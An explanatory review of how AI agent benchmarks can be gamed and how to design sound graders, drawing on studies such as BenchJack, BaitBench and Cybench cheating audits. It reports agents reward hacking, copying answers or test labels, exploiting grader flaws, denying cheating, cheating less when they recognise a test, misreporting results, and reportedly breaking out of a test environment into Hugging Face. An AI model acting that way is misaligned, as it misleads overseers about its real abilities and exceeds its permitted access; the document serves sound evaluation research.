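In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the evaluation software was poorly isolated from the agent, relied on output that the agent could influence, or both. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent real bug reports, then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. Before running the tests, the evaluation software restores the official test files but leaves other files that the agent has created. Some of these files can change the test results, which the software then relies on.

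BenchJack also listed 219 distinct flaws. This count is weaker evidence than the nine near-perfect scores, because Wang and colleagues ran the exploits behind those scores but say that some of the listed flaws may not be exploitable alone. The count is also a poor measure of severity, because most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. A benchmark with thirty flaws that each affect one task may be more reliable than one with a single flaw that affects every task.

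None of the ten benchmarks in BenchJack's audit was a scientific workflow benchmark. Science benchmarks that use the same containers and test scripts probably have similar flaws, but the audit can't show how common those flaws are. Terminal-Bench was among the nine. The cheating agent in Terminal-Bench-Science's review and the protected ledger in Autonomous Science Bench suggest that builders of science benchmarks have thought about the problem, though the audit included neither benchmark.

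### Repairing a benchmark

BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. After each successful attack, a second coding agent patches the flaws it exploited, and BenchJack attacks again. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% (somewhat less on AgentBench) to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

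These four are favourable cases because they were the ones on which the first round had worked. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after their first patches. Wang and colleagues explain that when an agent and its grader share an environment, patching the code doesn't separate them, so the builders have to redesign the benchmark. A result of zero hackable tasks also means only that this attacker found no exploit. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may miss the same flaws. A repair can also make a grader too strict, which the share of hackable tasks doesn't measure.

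It is much easier to start with a sound design. Wang and colleagues offer builders a checklist of 30 questions, six of them about isolation. For the dye task, their advice would come to something like this:

1. The simulator runs on its own machine and holds k. The agent can only send it requests and receive readings.
2. The simulator keeps the log of experiments, and the agent can't write to it.
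3. When the agent stops, the grader copies the results file out of the agent's environment and checks that it contains two plain numbers.
4. The grader compares the numbers with k on a machine the agent never had access to.

This design prevents agents from gaining points through shared software, readable answers or forged logs, but an agent can still get points for an inaccurate answer if the tolerance is too wide, or for a right answer that came from a bad analysis.

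### Points for doing nothing

Some flaws give points even when no one tries to exploit them. The agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses did better than a GPT-4o agent, which passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues published their two validity conditions in July 2025 as part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmark builders report their results.

Subtracting the 38% from other agents' scores would not correct them, because a real agent can fail tasks that an idle one passes, for instance by changing a ticket it should have left alone. The GPT-4o agent, for example, would end up at −3%. The control run shows that something is wrong with the benchmark, but the builders have to repair the tasks to find out how good the other agents are.

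KernelBench overestimated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points. It checks a program by comparing its outputs with a reference program's on random inputs (*fuzz testing*), and its inputs missed too many cases. Inputs are useful only if they affect the output. For example, the function relu(x) = max(0, x) is zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero passes if all the test inputs are negative. A scientific grader could have the same flaw if it tested an agent's analysis code only on recordings with no background, because code that never subtracts the background would pass.

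Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development. Security experts confirmed that the changes cut the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that errors in matching text led WebArena to overestimate agents' performance by only 5.2%. BenchJack later got a near-perfect score on the same benchmark without doing any of the work. The two results are compatible because the first is an estimate of the error in agents' scores, while BenchJack looked for the most an attacker could gain. To interpret a published score, we need to know how often ordinary agents exploit flaws in the evaluation software as an attacker would.

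### How often agents take the shortcut

Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' histories. If it had failed all of those tasks instead, its score would have been about 61%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models for reward hacking on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The instructions mention neither cheating nor evaluation. Every task has an honest solution, but the environment also contains shortcuts like those found in ordinary benchmarks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. It instead found an index meant for the grader and copied the answer from it, using only two calls.

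Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard tasks. The rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but different further training, took shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that heavy reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date.

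The zeros for the two Claude models are less certain than Thaman's upper limit of 1.3% implies. That limit would require about 275 independent observations, but each model attempted only 40 task instances and 35 chains of tasks, so the calculation seems to count each step of an instance as a separate observation. With 75 observations, the upper limit would be about 5%.

Shortcuts were also more common in longer chains, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm its own answer. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, o3's rate of shortcuts rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models' rates rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Either of those increases alone could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Scientific workflows are long, difficult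 and full of results the agent can't confirm, so low rates on easy tasks may not carry over to them.

Thaman hid unnecessary files, protected scoring files and verified intermediate steps. These isolation measures cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success on the tasks barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Most agents that had taken shortcuts could evidently do the work without them or were already failing the hidden checks.

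In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models text games with an attached file system, where they had planted shortcuts such as a solution file or a bug in the game's code. A program flags any use of a planted shortcut, so the researchers don't have to judge afterwards what the agent was doing. On average, the models used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of three-game sessions.

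The average hides large differences between kinds of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the solution in 1.8% of sessions and exploited the bug in 36%. Both models would have looked almost perfectly honest on a benchmark that tested only for leaked answers. The method is also strict, because it counts opening the solution file as cheating even if the agent never uses the answer.

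### Passes and honest solutions

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much cheating adds to a published score, which neither of these benchmarks shows. It audits every run of 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench. In each challenge, an agent has to break into a piece of software and find a secret string. Besides the pass rate, the paper reports a *solve rate*, which counts only the passes with no sign of cheating. Cheating meant either searching the web for a published solution or looking for the answer in the evaluation's own files.

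The researchers used three prompts: one with no rule about cheating, one that forbade it, and a severe one that threatened automatic failure. The pass and solve rates below for the last two prompts are calculated from their counts.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Solve rate | Tasks with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Cheating forbidden (21 models) | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
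| Severe warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

With no rule against cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no challenges. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges but solved only 2 of them without cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues report a pass rate of 41.5% and a solve rate, which excludes passes that involved cheating, of 26.1%. They attribute the whole gap to cheating. The gap shows how many passes involved cheating, but it exaggerates how far the pass rate overstates the models' ability, because the models had looked up solutions to challenges they could have solved themselves. When the researchers forbade cheating, the solve rate rose by about ten points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 8 of them without cheating, to 20 passes, all without cheating. The models' true ability is probably nearer 35%, which is below the pass rate but above the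 original solve rate.

It is also harsh to call some of what the agents did under the first prompt "cheating", since they had web search and no instruction against using it. Earlier audits of Cybench found less cheating, with signs of it in 0.3% of logs in one audit and in 3.4% of successful runs in another. The difference is partly because Kouremetis and colleagues counted failed attempts, used a broader definition and included a condition with no rule against web search.

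Even so, rules alone did not solve the problem. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating under the severe warning. For Gemini 3 Flash, the milder rule raised cheating attempts from 30.4% of tasks to 69.6%, and the severe one ended them. Cheating has also been found outside this set of challenges. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

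### Cheating that spreads between agents

These studies tested agents one at a time. The rates can be very different in scaffolds that run several agents together and let them read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code and fail the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

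When agents running on GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% did so in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that passing the tests they could see was enough for acceptance. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. A harmless-looking line about how grading works can therefore change a benchmark's scores.

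When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. When a model reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

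The pattern held for every OpenAI model Vaid tested and for two open models, but not for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule every time. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test accepted, it reported the faulty test.

The experiments are an extreme case. No honest submission could pass, whereas an agent in a sound benchmark can earn the same credit honestly. The record also contained cheating code that passed, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

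A single agent can also keep cheating from one task to the next. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern in repeated word games, where a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. They call this addictive, but by then the model also knew where the solution was. Both results are a reason for benchmarks to start each task in a new conversation, with old submissions hidden.

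### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%.

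However, some new models still cheat. Among Google's models from November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results are therefore better evidence about particular developers' models than about new models in general.

They also can't be compared with the older rates to show a decline, because Gray Swan counts other misbehavior besides attacks on a grader. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. Thaman's and Kouremetis's tasks, opportunities to cheat and definitions of cheating also differed from Gray Swan's. And with 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, so a low average can hide a flaw that the model exploits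 whenever it is present.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports much higher rates for the same models, from a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment put models into environments with deliberate temptations to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

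If this holds up, a low rate of cheating in a test may partly reflect the model recognising the test. Its passes there would still be honest, but a laboratory that relied on those scores could be misled, because the model might cheat more when nothing in the lab's instruments or data files indicates a test.

The remaining cheating may also be getting more elaborate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites several sources that saw exploits come to require more steps and more complex ones. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, to look for the answers to a security evaluation. Sealing off only the grader's folder would not have stopped them.

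## Right answers reached without the scientific work

Even if the evaluation software for the dye task is secure, an agent can submit 0.020 without measuring anything, for instance by using a published rate constant for that dye. The results file is the same as one from a careful experiment, so the grader passes it.

### Recalling a published result

Benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce or rediscover findings are the easiest to pass from memory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that these benchmarks take their answers from published papers, which are very likely to be in the models' training data.

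A *closed-book probe* measures the problem by giving a model the question without data or tools. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, using 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. They described only the input and output variables and asked each of fourteen models for the published formula five times. They counted a formula as reproduced if at least three of a model's five attempts matched it. All fourteen models reproduced 11 of the formulas, while 46 formulas were not reproduced by any model. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the most, at 44.1%.

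Huang and colleagues then altered the structure of each published formula, usually by adding terms, fitted the result to real data and used it as the ground truth in a simulator that the models could query. For the formulas that every model knew, the models recovered at least the published form 92% of the time, compared with 61% for the formulas that none knew. But they found the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they knew the original. One problem used the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration and which a chemist would think of first in the dye task. All fourteen models recovered the textbook form, but none found the complete altered law.

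The published formula earns half credit, so a model that submitted it every time without running an experiment would score 50%. Eight of the fourteen models scored between 46% and 53%. GPT-6 scored 72.5%, so it clearly did more than recall formulas. It found the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall.

Besides taking work, changing the true value in the data means giving the agent a hint that a real laboratory would not give. A physicist who saw a Higgs mass of 115 GeV in real data would suspect a detector fault before doubting the accepted value, so the instructions have to say that the value may differ from the known one.

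Closed-book probes cost less to run, but they can miss knowledge that a model recalls only when given the data. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, compares tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the models' training cutoffs. It found no strong sign of contamination, though the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate. It also argues that an agent that has seen the paper must still write code, run it and draw the conclusion from the output. This requirement reduces the advantage of having seen the paper, but an agent that remembers the conclusion can still use it to decide which outputs to trust and when to stop looking for errors.

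Building a benchmark on unpublished data would prevent agents from recalling the answers. But someone has to run the experiments, and outsiders cannot check the reference answers until the builders publish them, which makes recall possible.

### Looking the answer up

An agent with web access can find answers online that were not in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of contamination: a search may return a link to the benchmark's own pages, a page with the text or source of the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. They studied medical question sets, mostly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could read in full.

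On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent came across a page containing the answer for about a quarter of the questions. The answer it favored was right 19% of the time when it reached such a page and 79% of the time one turn later. Grading covers only the chosen option, so an answer found on a page scores the same as one the agent worked out.

It is harder to tell how much this raises a score. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The figure seems to come from comparing the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) with its accuracy on questions where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%), but the questions without suspicious links may simply be harder. The agent found an exposed answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which can explain at most 2 percentage points. On MedMCQA, by contrast, the agent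 did better on the questions without suspicious links.

Frequent exposure to answers can also make little difference to the score. Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set, but it scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on.

Anthropic had to correct published scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, because agents had reached some answers in unintended ways. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection method flagged 11 such answers in a run with several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. For the best single-agent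 run, Anthropic marked the 3 newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

Running the questions again is fairer to the model, but it works only if the new blocklist covers every leak. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. A later version of this process found three cases the first had missed. Checking only the answers marked correct would also miss some cases. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on training and evaluating search agents, describes an agent that found a published correction to a BrowseComp answer but was still marked wrong.

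Blocking whole categories of website can remove useful sources along with leaked answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no exposed answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Blocking PubMed would stop the leak, but it would also remove the literature that a medical researcher is supposed to read. A frozen collection of documents gives every agent the same sources, but it no longer tests how agents cope with the live web.

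### Working the answer out from general knowledge or the format

An agent may also know enough about the world to guess well, even if it has never seen the question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models on BrowseComp without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 did best, answering 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt could range from about 14%, if it was occasionally right on many questions, to 44.5%, if it was always right on fewer.

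*LiveBrowseComp* gave models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%. The paper takes this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The fall alone does not show much, because dropping a guess that has no support is fairly good scientific practice. The search records are better evidence, since more than half of the queries started from the model's own ideas rather than from something it had retrieved.

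*LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. The questions will be useful only for a short time, because the facts will end up in the training data of later models.

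The answer format can make guessing even easier. Suppose a version of the dye task asks why the dye fades, and the plausible causes are light, heat, oxygen and acid. The grader allows three attempts and passes the agent if any of them names the right cause. An agent that guesses three different causes passes 3/4 = 75% of the time. If the attempts are separate runs with no memory of earlier guesses, the agent may repeat a guess, and the rate falls to 1 − (3/4)³ = 58%.

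If a task has four possible causes and allows three attempts, agents that make three different guesses will pass 75% of the time. When a share p of agents can find the cause and the rest guess this way, the pass rate is p + 0.75(1 − p), so a pass rate of 80% means that only 20% of the agents can do the work. Allowing a single attempt lowers the guessing rate to 25%. General knowledge can raise the guessing rate, and an agent that uses it to rule out two of the causes without an experiment will always pass within three attempts.

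Anthropic's structural biology test asks what a biological molecule does, given its structure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.3% when choosing from a list of answers and 28.4% when writing its own. Random guessing cannot explain the gap. A model that knew 28.4% of the answers and guessed the rest would reach 88.3% only with about 1.2 options per question, and the lists were long. If the questions in the two versions are comparable, the options probably helped the model recognise or eliminate answers. Open questions prevent this but are harder to grade, and an overly strict grader could account for part of the gap.

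### Using leaked test labels

In many data-analysis tasks, the agent builds a predictive model from training data, and the grader checks the model's predictions on separate test data against the correct answers, called *labels*. An agent that obtains these labels can submit them as its predictions and receive the score of a very accurate model.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 102 tasks from 44 published papers. In preliminary tests, some agents read the test labels and reported them without training anything. The benchmark therefore replaces the labels in the agent's copy with dummy values such as −1 and keeps the real ones for grading. It also omits five random data points from each test set, so that if a program loads the public version, as a memorised script would, its predictions no longer match the grader's list.

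These changes take little work and still make sense, although the models of 2024 are out of date. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 32.4% of the tasks without expert help. Chen and colleagues had to skip the deletion where it would have damaged the data, for example by leaving holes in a map. Dummy labels also do not help if the real ones are online. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asks agents to build their own cheap solution to a large workload, therefore blocks web addresses that expose the test labels or models trained on them. Because the blocklist may have gaps, a judge model also audited all 60 runs.

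Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, describe a way to detect whether an AI system has used test labels. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. In an invented classification task, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. No method can predict random flips, so accuracy well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest that the system had seen the labels.

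No such peeking turned up in 20 runs of each system. But in four runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% because it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset. The papers it wrote sometimes did not mention this, and a grader that read only the reported accuracy would have ranked these runs first.

### BaitBench and shortcuts inside the data

The relation between test data and training data can also give answers away. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants such shortcuts in three prediction tasks, each a synthetic table with 50 columns of numbers. The agent edits a program, scores it on a public test set any number of times and keeps the best version. The researchers then score that version on hidden data where the shortcut does not work.

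The first shortcut is easiest to picture with the dye. Suppose the table lists dye samples, several from each bottle, and each bottle fades a little faster or slower for reasons that the columns do not record. The value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise,

where βᵀx is the part that the measurements x can predict and b_e is the bottle's own offset. The same bottles appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can average a bottle's known results and capture b_e as well. The hidden samples come from new bottles, where only βᵀx helps.

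In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same target value, so copying that value beats any real model. The third task's labels are random coin flips, so no program's expected score on hidden data is above 50%, and the right response is to report that the data contain no signal.

Seven agents made 180 runs each, half of them with an added rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlap between the datasets. Two model judges (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, and a third judge from another developer arrived at 59.5%. By the first two judges, the rates were:

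| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of that. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without). Kimi K2.5 looks better than it was because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Its rate in the other runs was 46.8%.

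The rate of reward hacking also varied widely by task. Agents used the bottle-like shortcut in 82.5% of runs and the near-copies in 72.5%, but the judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs on the coin-flip task.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents often submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. The evidence that agents noticed the exploits is stronger than the evidence that they recognised them as invalid. In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always showed that they had noticed the shortcut or had doubts about the method. They less often said that anything was wrong with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its solution in 34.7% of these runs and submitted it anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1% and mostly described the shortcut as a successful strategy.

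The label "reward hacking" is also broad, since the judges could apply it to a program with clean code if its public score was much better than its hidden one. Without the added rule, the instructions asked for the lowest error on the public test set, and using a bottle's past results is sensible when future samples will come from the same bottles. The 54.0% with the rule is therefore the fairer figure, though still high.

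BaitBench has only three kinds of exploit, all in synthetic tables, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Prasad and colleagues call their result a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they can. But the result could equally be too high for real research, because the tasks were built around an easy shortcut, while real data are messier and shortcuts in them are harder to spot.

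### Trying many analyses and reporting the best

An agent can fit a test set without seeing any labels if it can check its score repeatedly. The smallest coin-flip task in BaitBench has 20 public test rows. A program that guesses at random gets 50% of them right on average, but an agent that scores 20 independent random programs and keeps the best can expect about 71%. On the largest version, which has 20,000 test rows, the expected best score from the same search is below 51%. The grader receives only the chosen program and its score, which don't show that the agent tried 19 others.

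Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems select experiments by their test scores. They took five finished experiments from a project, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the top experiment 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. After the swap, it chose the former top experiment 31.5% of the time and the former bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top experiment. These shifts show that the systems select on test results. They don't show how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper, because real test scores seldom contradict validation scores so sharply.

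Most scientific analyses have no test set, and analysts have to choose among methods. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one.

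Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects from the same data. The gap between their results was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same question. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relation between immigration and welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose its final model.

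A reader of the final reports would have noticed little. Across four such questions, 86% of the analyses passed a review by another model. In a sample of 40 analyses, 78% satisfied at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics. The human reviewers often disagreed, so that figure is less reliable than it looks, but a grader that sees only the report has no better information than they had.

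Openly asking an agent for a confirming result can change its verdict rather than its estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents to pick the defensible analysis closest to the hypothesis. The share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and barely changed for the other. The first agent's overall verdict still flipped, in one run because the agent loosened its significance threshold to accept p = 0.10.

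Some people already use agents at work to search for the result they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In some sessions the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable readings, and some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result. The company now audits sessions for such searches.

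Miao and colleagues propose a check called the *m-value*, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and record many analyses. Of the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if nobody had selected which analysis to report. A low m-value marks a result as unusual, but an unusual result can be correct. If 95 of 100 agents forgot the blank in the dye task, the correct rate constant would look suspicious.

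When there is a test set, the simplest defence is to give only the grader access to it and score one frozen submission, as HEP-Ex-Bench does with its unseen datasets. The agent then loses useful feedback, and a trivial formatting mistake can make a good analysis fail. The protection also weakens over time, because developers who test every new version on the same fixed set are repeating the search, only more slowly.

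### When prior knowledge counts as a shortcut

Using prior knowledge is a legitimate part of scientific work, and a benchmark that penalised every use of it would favour agents that know less. A chemist who starts the dye task already expects the dye to fade exponentially and the glass to absorb some light. An agent without these expectations would waste most of its samples. Scientists also use known results to check new ones.

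A workable test is whether the agent's answer would have changed if the facts had been different. If the dye faded at a rate of 0.030, an agent that used its prior knowledge to choose experiments and then reported the results would report 0.030, while an agent that copied 0.020 from a paper would still report 0.020. Benchmark builders can apply this test directly by changing the ground truth, as TwinLab-Bench does with its altered causes. When the data are real and the builders cannot change them, the grader can require evidence from the run. This is a weaker check, because an agent can carry out experiments for show and then report the value it already had in mind.

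Benchmark designers have to specify in the instructions whether the agent should report its own measurement or the best estimate from everything known, because the two can differ. Suppose the literature gives a rate constant of 0.016 and the agent measures 0.020, both with an uncertainty of 0.002. Averaging them gives 0.018, which is a reasonable best estimate in ordinary science, but a grader that accepts only 0.019 to 0.021 would fail it.

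Whether a remembered answer should count as a pass also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Recall is fine for someone who only wants correct answers, but a pass earned that way would mislead a laboratory that wants to know whether the agent can measure a dye nobody has studied. A benchmark advertised as a test of experimental work has to be judged by the laboratory's standard.

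## Checking results by files, numbers and changes of state

Even when an agent cannot copy the answer to the dye task, the grader may pass a bad measurement or fail a good one. To check a result without relying on the agent's own report, a benchmark needs a fixed starting state, a pass condition that its builders wrote down beforehand, and evidence the agent cannot forge. It also needs to accept every valid method.

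In the dye task, every run would begin with the same supply of fresh dye, the same instrument settings and an empty results file. Otherwise the grader couldn't distinguish what the agent did from what was already there. The grader might accept a rate constant within 5% of the true one, in units of per second. It would use the simulator's log as evidence, which the agent can't write to. It would also have to accept a correct result obtained without measuring a blank.

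The evidence a grader checks may include values that the agent typed in. In some tasks in *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, the agent orders goods and can set the unit price. A grader that added up the typed prices would reward an agent for typing low ones. Anchor's grader instead multiplies the quantity by the price in the vendor's offer, and separately checks that the typed price matches the offer.

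### Comparing the state before and after

When a task consists of changing records, the grader can compare the environment before and after the run. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, use this method to produce training tasks for agents. A reference run first carries out the task. If S₀ is the initial state and S_g is the state after the reference run, the target change is

Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g),

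where Diff lists everything added, deleted or modified. An agent whose run ends in state S_τ succeeds if

Diff(S₀, S_τ) ≡ Δ.

To pass, an agent must have made every target change and left no other changes in place at the end. Suppose the task is to update Alice's address. A grader that checks only whether tool calls succeeded would pass an agent that updated Bob's address by mistake. A rubric that mentions only Alice would pass an agent that changed both addresses. A grader that expects a particular sequence of calls would fail an agent that updated Alice's address in a different way. Comparing the states before and after the run gives the right verdict in all three cases.

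The sign ≡ means equality under agreed rules. For example, a new record may be assigned a different ID number in each run, so the grader replaces these numbers with a placeholder. It also ignores the order of lists unless the data encode the order explicitly. Ignoring order works for a shopping cart, but it would make a shuffled list of absorbance readings count as unchanged unless each reading included its time.

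For training, Fei and colleagues also give partial credit of M/(N + U), where N is the number of required changes, M is the number the agent made correctly, and U is a penalty for unwanted changes. An agent that makes one of two required changes and adds an unrelated record with two fields scores 1/(2 + 2), or 25%.

An agent in a laboratory might report the right rate constant but overwrite the raw recording. Unwanted changes like this are common enough to check for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised. About three quarters of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the goal counted as met whatever the agent did. On clear requests, the rate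 was 4.1%.

A state check can also detect when an agent has carried out an action twice. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes tasks in which the reply to an action is inconclusive, so the agent doesn't know whether the action took effect. If a request to inject dye times out and the agent repeats it, the sample may contain a double dose, even if the agent reports only one injection.

A comparison of end states covers only what the environment records. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found two end states in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, that the checks had accepted as equal. The same later request gave different results in each because the checks had left out the state of a random-number generator. In a real laboratory, the unrecorded difference might be whether a lamp has warmed up.

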